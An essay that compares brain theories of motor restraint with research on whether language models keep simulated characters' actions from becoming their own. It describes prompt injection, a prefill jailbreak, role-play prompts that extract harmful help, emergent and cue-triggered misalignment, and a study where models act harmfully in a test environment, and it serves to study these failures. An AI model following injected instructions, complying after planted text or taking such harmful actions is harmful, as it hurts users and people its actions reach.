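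Sometimes the sight of another hand does move people. In the rubber hand illusion, a person whose real hand is hidden sees a fake one beside it and comes to feel that the fake hand is hers. Limanowski and colleagues describe involuntary movements of the hidden hand towards the fake one. In their explanation, seeing the fake hand makes the brain predict that her own hand will feel as if it is in that place, and this prediction triggers reflexes that move her hand. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (2022) adds that vision usually dominates in this illusion because it is more precise than proprioception. This is good support for the idea that what a person sees can set off her reflexes. But the movements happen when she takes the hand for her own, so they don't show what would happen if she knew it was someone else's.

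### What sets the precision?

Critics can object that active inference explains too much, because theorists choose the precisions after seeing the results. Brown and colleagues found that movement failed when they reduced attenuation, but in Limanowski and colleagues' later model of pointing, raising the precision of the body's signals left movement fairly normal and greatly exaggerated the reflexes, as happens after some strokes. Brown and colleagues also speculated that people with Parkinson's disease, who have trouble starting movements, might have normal attenuation and imprecise predictions. Limanowski and colleagues report that these patients have little or no attenuation when off their medication, and count this as evidence for the theory.

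The theory has made at least one risky prediction that turned out largely right. Brown and colleagues predicted that people with functional movement disorders, who have symptoms such as paralysis without neurological damage, would not press too hard in the force-matching task. Limanowski and colleagues report that these patients do show less attenuation than other people. Shipp and colleagues also made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. They suggested that the corticospinal neurons that fall silent when a monkey watches a grasp normally keep the monkey's reflexes sensitive, and predicted that similar cells would exist in a part of the cortex that receives signals from the muscles.

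In *Action Prevents Error*, Jona Vance accepts that the brain tries to minimise prediction error but rejects the idea that movement begins with an error for reflexes to remove. He proposes instead that people act to prevent errors from arising. If he is right, turning down the precision of errors in the limbs can't be what keeps a watcher still, because those errors don't cause movement.

A larger difficulty is that precision may only be a new name for the gate. Limanowski and colleagues attribute the involuntary copying seen in catatonia, Tourette syndrome and frontal damage to a loss of control over precision. Unless we know what normally controls precision, this explains little more than saying that the patients have lost some restraint. Shipp and colleagues list the origin of precision as an open question. Limanowski and colleagues suggest that brain chemicals such as acetylcholine and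 dopamine adjust precision, but the release of those chemicals would still have to depend on some signal that the movement is someone else's, or that the person should keep still.

A person can't easily tell from her body's signals alone whether she is acting or watching someone else act. Limanowski and colleagues suggest that weakened sensations are a cue that a person is acting voluntarily. But if her brain also turns down her body's signals when she watches someone else, weak signals could mean either.

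Active inference is therefore compatible with more than one account of restraint. If the brain lowers the reflexes' precision because it attributes the movement to someone else, the theory is a version of the self-other account. If the brain lowers the precision whenever moving would be inappropriate, the theory is closer to the general-control account. Active inference fits the separation account less well. In the theory, the same internal states represent an action whether we perform it or watch it, but recordings from monkeys' premotor cortex often show different patterns for acting and watching.

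Researchers could help settle this by measuring the stretch reflex in a hand muscle while people watch another person's hand, watch a moving dot, or hold back a movement they have prepared. If the reflex weakened only when people watched the hand, that would favour the self-other account. If it weakened whenever they had to keep still, that would favour general control. If it did not weaken while they watched, something other than the precision of their reflexes would have to be keeping them still.

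## Does a system that only predicts have anything to hold back?

In active inference, a prediction about the body becomes a movement because reflexes make it come true. A language model has no body, but the software that runs it similarly turns predictions into text. The model is a network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model.

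Suppose the text is "The dragon opened its" and the model assigns 60% to "mouth", 30% to "wings" and 10% to "eyes". In about six runs out of ten, the software will write "mouth", and the model will then predict what follows "The dragon opened its mouth". Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of a story. The model only makes predictions, but each one helps determine the text used for the next.

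Nothing like this happens in pre-training, the first stage of training. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, shows how the phrase "The answer is a question" becomes four exercises, such as predicting "is" after "The answer". Whatever the model predicts, the next exercise uses the real text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model's output in pre-training therefore never affects what it sees next, and that the model has no incentive to recognise its own words. An essay called *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais* compares the terms used for such models with those of predictive theories of the brain, and the two match well except on action. A brain can reduce its prediction error by moving, but a network in pre-training can only revise its predictions.

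A person can imagine a swindler's whole speech without saying any of it, because imagining happens in the brain and speaking also takes muscles. A language model mostly has to write out a simulation to run it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and remembers it, but a chatbot can give answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different one. The contrast is less sharp than it was, since software can give a model a hidden notepad, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models with further training often settle on a topic before they write the first word.

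### The case that a predictor needs no gate

*Simulators* distinguishes the model, which it calls the simulator, from the characters in the model's text, which it calls simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam but don't fail the exam when the student gets an answer wrong. Similarly, a model can write both a villain's threat and the hero's escape, so it makes little sense to attribute the villain's aims to the model.

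On this view, the context determines who is speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a model the start of a story in which Linda asks David, an ex-colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continues with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To write that, it has to represent what David wants, but the harm to Linda happens only in the story.

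Restraint would make the predictor worse. Suppose that in stories of a certain kind the villain threatens the hero 80% of the time and lets him go 20% of the time. Pre-training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what came next. A model that forecasts the threat at 80% has an average penalty of 0.50. A model that held back and forecast it at 20% would have an average penalty of 1.33. Pre-training therefore works against any restraint that makes the model predict fewer threats than the stories contain.

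*Simulators* argues against the idea that there is an agent behind the characters that cares only about playing roles. It says such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict and to avoid being switched off, and that pre-training gives a model no reason to do either. Shanahan and colleagues agree that it is "role-play all the way down". They argue that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, it was playing a kind of character common in its training text, not revealing a true self.

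*Chatbot apologies* (2025) discusses a related view in philosophy, that a chatbot cannot literally assert anything and its users treat its output as assertion in a kind of make-believe. If so, a chatbot's threat is not really a threat. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the characters people talk to are real in a way that Frodo Baggins isn't, and that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to them. Even then, the threat would be the character's, and the predictor underneath would still only be forecasting.

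A pure predictor does have to hold back some of what it knows. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, and her brother moves them to a coat while she is out. To predict where Anna will look, a model has to keep "coat" from determining its answer. *PICTURE* (2026), a paper on how language models reason about other minds, objects that existing methods typically delete whatever the character doesn't know from the text, which is like making the Stroop task easier by erasing the word. Inhibitory control, it argues, means leaving the information in place and suppressing the response to it. People face the same demand in the Director task. But this kind of control makes the simulation more accurate. It helps the model write Anna's mistaken line and does nothing to stop a simulated action from being carried out.

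### The case that it does

Once someone uses a model, its output is no longer only a forecast. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can cause real harm by playing a role, and that someone who had sent real money to a swindler would take little comfort in learning that the swindler was only a character.

A network's training does not determine which of its predictions become actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that the same training can teach a model both what an environment does and what an agent in it does, because the model learns both by predicting the next piece of text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a computer would display after a command, such as the error message from a script that runs out of memory, without anyone having to run the script. Another model could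 predict the command that an engineer would type next, and a program could run it. Both models produce text, and only the software around them determines whether that text serves as a simulation or an action. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in language agents, which are programs built around a language model. The program stores some text as the agent's beliefs and some as its plans, and the text works as beliefs or plans because of the program's rules for using each kind.

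The claim that a represented action tends to become a real one is the weakest step in the argument for a gate in people, but it is easy to establish for a language model with tools. If the software samples a command in the right format and nothing checks it, the command runs. Pre-training doesn't mark any simulated actions as ones not to carry out, because nothing executes the model's output during pre-training.

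Further training, called post-training, also changes what the model is predicting. Developers take conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer, or the ones that succeed at a task. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that this typically trains only the Assistant's side of the conversation. The model learns to write the kind of reply that was reinforced, which may not be what a person would probably have written. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models without this training, and warned that afterwards the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down.

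### Mistaking one's own acts for evidence

A predictor that acts has another problem, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that has learned from the expert sees her open box 1, and works out the probability that the prize is there:

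(1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it opens box 1 half the time. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. The correct probability is still ½, because a random choice is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Their remedy is to update on what happens after the model acts, but not on the fact that it chose the action. The error matters less when the model's input is enough to work out what the expert knew.

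Ortega and colleagues compare their remedy to the copy of each motor command that the brain is thought to send to its sensory systems. Brass similarly argues that people need a way to tell their own intentions from the movements they see. Labeling an action as one's own or someone else's doesn't by itself stop it, but a mechanism that blocked actions based on whose they were would need such a label.

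Marks and colleagues describe a trick that exploits the lack of such labels. Someone who can write the opening of the Assistant's reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", can often get the model to comply with a harmful request. The model treats the planted words as evidence about what kind of Assistant this is and continues the reply to match.

### One sentence in three settings

Suppose a model writes "Please pay the attached invoice today." The sentence might be a swindler's line in a story, or a quotation from an email, if a user has asked whether that email is genuine. It might also be part of a tool call, which is text in a set format that software reads as a command, in this case to send an email to a company's accountant.

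| Where the sentence appears | Whose words they are | What happens once the model writes them | What a gate should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | The swindler's | Someone reads a line of dialogue | Nothing |
| Quoted email | The sender's | The user sees what the email asks for | Allow the quotation, but keep the model from paying the invoice |
| Tool call | The Assistant's | The software sends the email, and the accountant may pay | Stop it unless the user wanted it sent |

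After "Please pay the attached", the model might give "invoice" a probability of 90% in all three settings. That probability doesn't indicate whether money will move. The story can even contain the whole command, if the model writes out what the swindler types into his computer. Software that ran every command it found in the model's text would then send the fictional email. Developers can prevent this by reserving special markers for real tool calls. The fictional command then has a form that doesn't trigger any action, which is close to the separation account.

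### Between representing a character and writing as one

The network could contain a gate that lets the model represent the swindler's next line but keeps the model from writing it. A refusal doesn't show that such a gate exists, because the model may be predicting that the Assistant would decline to write the line. In that case, the model refuses by following its prediction, without suppressing anything.

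Marks and colleagues give an example of how hard it is to tell from outside whether anything is being held back. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It might learn to simulate Alice hiding what she knows, which would be holding something back, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up.

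Marks and colleagues also describe several views of what post-training adds. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own, although training may add a gate, something like a content filter over everything the characters produce. In another, the network is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. It would then be holding back its own aims, and the villain's line would be irrelevant. They think the evidence weighs against strong forms of the alien view, partly because post-trained models mostly go back to continuing text like ordinary predictors outside a conversation.

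To show that a gate exists here, researchers would have to find the swindler's line represented in the network while the model writes something else, then make the model write the line by disabling a particular part of the network. The evidence would be stronger if this did not affect the model's other abilities. If they found no trace of the line, the model would be more like Bob.

### Between other people's words and the model's own turn

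In a conversation, the software marks which text came from the user, a document, or the Assistant. A gate here would let the model read and accurately report an instruction in the quoted email without following it. If the model paid the invoice because of that instruction, it would resemble Lhermitte's patients, who used whatever he put within their reach.

Researchers could test this by keeping the sentence the same and changing only the label for who wrote it. If the model then behaved differently, that would show it uses the label, but an ordinary predictor would use it too, since people also treat a quoted request differently from their own plan. Better evidence would be that the model represents the instruction equally well under both labels, but the instruction influences its actions under only one. Asvin G. and Lindsey, and also *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), report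 that post-trained models can recognise when they are reading their own output and that models without post-training can't. A gate could use that information, but a model's ability to recognise its own words doesn't show that it refuses to act on other people's.

### Between a written command and a real one

The simplest place for a gate is outside the network. Software can refuse to run a command the model writes, run it in an isolated copy of the system, or ask a person first. Like REM atonia, this gate acts on the output regardless of what happens inside, but unlike atonia it can be selective, for instance by blocking payments and allowing searches. Anyone with access to the software can easily check for such a gate by comparing the commands the model wrote with the ones that ran.

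*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) suggests that a model has little or no gate of its own between writing that it will do something harmful and doing it. When the researchers inserted a harmful choice into a model's answer, the model took the harmful action in a test environment about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% after an inserted refusal. Any restraint the model had in that experiment must therefore have worked mostly before a choice was written down.

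Checking commands also doesn't prevent a system's text from leading people to act. A chatbot with no tools can still write "Please pay the attached invoice today", and a reader who believes it may then make the payment.

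## Do language models keep playing a character apart from acting as themselves?

A language model can write a villain's threats in a story and then answer the next question politely. Perhaps the network represents the villain and the Assistant in different forms, or perhaps something in it keeps the villain's behavior from carrying over to the Assistant. Most experiments on this question date from 2026, and many examine the network's internal states as well as its text.

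### The Assistant as one character among many

For each token, a network computes thousands of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as a position in a space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant's position in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and asked each role the same 240 questions under five different prompts. Another model judged whether each reply was in character. They averaged the activations over each role's in-character replies to get one position per role, and did the same for replies given without a role.

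The Assistant Axis is the average position of the default replies minus the average position of the roles. In an invented example with only two activations, default replies average (6, 2) and three roles average (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 1), so the average of the roles is (2, 2). The axis is then (4, 0), so only the first activation measures how Assistant-like a reply is.

Lu and colleagues found nearly the same axis when they left out the default replies and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. This is evidence that the axis is meaningful, since subtracting one average from another always gives some direction. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, roles such as bards and ghosts were at the other, and the default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Pushing the activations along the axis also changed how the models behaved. When Qwen was told to act as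 an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a Chinese laboratory had developed it. After a push away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. Pushing models without post-training towards the Assistant end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant. The default self therefore seems to be built from characters the model had already learned, although its position is distinct from that of most roles.

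Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three models. These models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A user's latest message was a good predictor of the next reply's position on the axis, but a poor predictor of the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists kept the models at the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away.

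The researchers used activation capping to hold the models in place. Capping sets a minimum position along the axis, raises any reply below it to that minimum, and changes nothing else. The table continues the invented example with a minimum of 4.

| Reply | Activations | Position along the axis | After capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with code | (5, 3) | 5 | (5, 3) |
| Late in a talk about loneliness | (3, 5) | 3 | (4, 5) |

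Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. The harmful requests came with instructions to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, these instructions worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. But the axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant, not how dangerous it is. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, though only the demon readily helps with a crime.

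The Assistant's position also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the calculation in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. They compared each axis with the English one on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Spanish scored 0.911 and Swahili 0.378, while two separate English calculations agreed at 0.969. Languages with more text on the web tended to be closer to English, except Chinese, at 0.621. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary replies fell below the minimum that suits English, so capping at that minimum would alter them.

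The differences between languages had only a small effect on behaviour. Pushing the model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis made it give harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing it along the English axis. Yoo and colleagues relied on machine translations that nobody had checked by hand. Still, if the model had a single Assistant, represented the same way in every language, the directions should not have differed so much.

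### What a role keeps of the Assistant

A character the model plays in conversation is closer to the Assistant than a character in a story it writes. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied this in Gemma-3-4B, a small model, using a tool that breaks activations into features, many with a recognisable meaning. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy, and it also wrote stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from each of the four roles. Nearly all the features tied to the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories.

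Danilov and colleagues also found two features that behaved like a switch between speaking as the Assistant and speaking in character. One was active in 4.3% of ordinary replies, 45% of the teacher's replies, at least 97.5% of the other roles' replies and all the stories. When the researchers suppressed both, the model wrote like an assistant trying to play a character.

The switch resembles the motor-intent signal that separated attempted from imagined speech, because it marks how the model is speaking while other features supply what it says. But the model writes the words whichever way the switch is set, so the switch doesn't hold a simulated action back. The switch can also turn on at the wrong time. For example, it was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to users who described their own or others' stress or directed it at the model, and in 16% of its replies to anger. Some of these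 replies became theatrical.

Playing a role also seems to leave a model's representation of what is true mostly unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They used it to score falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised those scores by only 0.05, although the model claimed to be the character almost every time. The model stood by such a claim 14% of the time when challenged.

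Training that produced broadly harmful behaviour raised the classifier's scores for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair because the two kinds of training involved different falsehoods. And the classifier may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model treats it as true.

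### A character in the text who isn't speaking

In February 2026 an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces this to the software, which sent the model the description of Paul at the start of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model still had the earlier conversation, with Paul in it.

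Fraile Navarro then compared sessions in which the software sent the description every time with sessions in which it sent the description only once. Each session received between 1 and 15 automated check-ins before the user's message. The agent failed in none of the 20 sessions where the software sent the description every time and in 37 of the 40 where it sent it only once. When the software sent the description only once, a rich conversation with a person kept the agent in character in all 20 sessions, but a single automated check-in was enough to make it break character.

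Some agents went back to normal conversation after the user corrected them, but this could be misleading. When Fraile Navarro asked them "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 whose software had kept sending the description. A model can therefore read text that includes a character without speaking as that character. But the experiments examined only what the agents wrote, and "I'm Claude" was a correct answer. The model may have had too little reason to go on being Paul, in which case no gate had failed.

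### Does the actor show through the role?

Even a model that stays in character may act more like its default self than like the character. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* with 40 stories and scripts and six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They stopped each story a little past the middle, gave a model the characters' personalities, goals and memories, and had it play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also had the model choose again with the character's name, location and factual memories, but without the personality and goals.

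A judging model sorted every choice into one of five levels by how hard the character pushed: giving way, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing, or crossing a line by force, theft or deception. Without seeing the choice, it also judged from the character's description which levels would suit the character. The table covers the 2,824 decisions by characters who had passed interviews testing whether the model still got their identities right.

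| | Lowest of the six models | Highest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without the persona already suited the character | 72% | 81% |
| Persona changed the choice to one that suited the character | 7% | 18% |
| Model kept its default choice although it didn't suit the character | 6% | 11% |

Models looked faithful to their characters largely because the characters wanted what the models would have done anyway. When the two differed, the model's default was more often the milder choice. One character, Isolde, put her own supremacy above any moral restraint and said so at every interview. Yet when her personality called for force, the model playing her backed down, just as it did without her personality.

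Also, only 7 of the 240 stories ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central conflict. The six models may not be the cause, because the same additional model determined the outcome of every action. The comparison of single decisions avoids this problem, since only the persona changed.

Zhang and colleagues' default is also not quite the Assistant. At the decisions where the character's personality called for crossing a line, models given that personality crossed it 80% of the time, and models without it still did so 66% of the time. The character's name, memories and predicament were evidently enough to put a model partly in character. The caution that remained resembles the egocentricity bias in the touch experiments, where a woman's own feeling affected her judgement of someone else's. Neither result shows that anything holds back the character or the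 other person.

### Does a trait leak from training into conduct?

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or flattery. The method resembles the one for the Assistant Axis. Researchers prompt a model to be evil and then to be kind, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. They can then track the trait in new replies, or strengthen it by pushing the activations along that direction. Chen's team found that training a model on a narrow set of examples could shift it along these directions.

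Such training can change behaviour far outside its subject. Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in response to unrelated questions, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The models did not become broadly harmful when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This suggested that a model learns from what an action implies about the character who does it, as an account like Marks and colleagues' would predict.

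Two 2026 papers disagree about whether the trained model has taken on a villain's persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open models. Adjusting a single feature made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring harmful models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found stories about villains and domination.

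*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model hasn't switched persona. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training examples in the original model's activations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only prompted to be evil didn't show this pattern. They also found a direction for misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more harmful, so the two models didn't share one evil direction.

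Both could be right. Harmful training might strengthen a villain's features mostly for questions like those in the training examples. The trait would then spread widely but unevenly.

### Calling it role-play

If a model learns from what its behaviour implies about its character, developers might stop bad behaviour from spreading beyond the training examples by giving it an innocent explanation. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour and remove it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings.

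Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the behaviour often survives and returns when given the right cue. GPT-4.1 models that had written insecure code for teaching gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers framed the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were harmful. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

An earlier study trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues tested role-play directly by repeating the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time when given that instruction and almost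 never without it.

The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the models play Hitler in a substantial share of replies, although it means the opposite of the training instruction. The models were therefore probably not holding the character back until they recognised a request for role-play. They more likely tied it to wording like that of the training instruction, much as a person's habit might return in the room where she learned it. Framing bad behaviour as role-play therefore limits where it appears, but doesn't keep it within fiction.

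Training a model on its own outputs helped somewhat. Under the original training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

### Whose emotion is it?

People can catch a feeling from someone else even when they know whose it is. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the emotions of different speakers. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found a direction in its activations for each emotion.

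The same directions influenced the Assistant's own choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, then pushed it along one emotion's direction while it read about some of them. It chose those activities more often when pushed towards "blissful" and less often when pushed towards "hostile". These directions therefore come close to being shared representations, since the model uses them to portray a character's feelings and they also affect what the Assistant chooses. The result doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

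In conversations between two speakers, though, the model represented the speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion in nearly unrelated directions. Similarly, separate patterns in the premotor cortex of monkeys can represent doing an action and watching it. The model used the same direction for the user's emotion during the user's turn as for the Assistant's emotion during the Assistant's turn, so the division is between whoever is speaking and the other person, not between the Assistant and everyone else. The result was similar when Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

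The model therefore separates the current speaker from the other speaker, and the Assistant is only sometimes the current speaker. This separation may be enough to keep an angry user from making the Assistant's next reply angry, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Agents that take the other side

When two language models talk to each other, one of them sometimes takes over the other's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different roles. For example, one agent booked a hotel room for a customer while the other sold rooms for the hotel. In some conversations, the customer's agent began to write like the hotel's agent and proposed a package to the seller. Depending on the model, this happened in 5% to 70% of negotiations, starting on average around the seventh or eighth turn. The deal usually still went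 through, so checking only whether the agents finished their task would not have revealed the switch.

Stronger instructions reduced this echoing only modestly, and letting models reason for longer made almost no difference. Requiring each agent to state its role before every message worked better, lowering the rate among GPT and Claude models to about 9%. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *SPASM* (2026) also reports much more echoing when the software simply joins the conversation's messages together.

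Echoing looks like imitation behaviour, and the effect of reminders makes the two look more alike, since many of the dementia patients who copied gestures also seemed to need reminders to stop. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an argument that language models lack executive control, the ability to keep attention on a task as distractions build up. If so, role drift would fit the general-control account of copying better than an account based on failure to tell self from other.

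But an echoing agent may be returning to its default, as Paul did, rather than copying its partner. Agents playing customers slipped far more often than agents playing sellers, and a helpful seller is much like the Assistant. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found that three models told to be cold became warmer over 100 turns and sarcastic ones became less harsh, in both cases moving towards the model's normal behaviour. Researchers could separate the explanations by pairing a customer's agent with a rude or eccentric partner. The agent should become more like its partner if it is copying, and helpful if it is returning to its default.

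### Reading an instruction or following it

In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or email that a user will ask a model to read. A model that follows the instruction resembles Lhermitte's patients, as does one that pays the invoice in a quoted email.

The likeness fails in two ways. Patients usually know how to use a glass without being told to drink from it, while developers train the Assistant specifically to follow written instructions. A person also sees a glass but hears a request, whereas a model receives the user's request and the text of the email as one sequence of tokens, in which only markers and wording indicate the source. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, but Fraile Navarro cites evidence that models don't follow this ranking reliably when certain instructions conflict. The model's mistake may be closest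 to the social explanation of the patients' behaviour, in which they misjudged what the examiner wanted.

### Separation, a gate or neither

| Finding | Best reading | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions of the current and the other speaker | Separate representations | They follow whose turn it is, not who is the Assistant |
| Facts during role-play | Separate representations, mostly | Training can alter both |
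| Switch between Assistant and character | Separate modes, with a switch that can flip at the wrong time | The model writes the words in either mode |
| Harmful conduct that returns with a cue | Possibly a gate that can fail | It could be a habit tied to the cue |
| Echoing, and models' caution in stories | Neither | Researchers examined only what the models wrote |

None of these findings clearly shows that a model has a gate of its own. Activation capping is a gate, but researchers added it. The best place to look for a model's own gate is behavior that returns with a cue, because the same model behaves well or badly depending on a few words. As with the swindler's line, researchers would have to find the harmful answer represented in the network while the model writes a harmless one. They could start with the villain's features that Vetter and colleagues identified.
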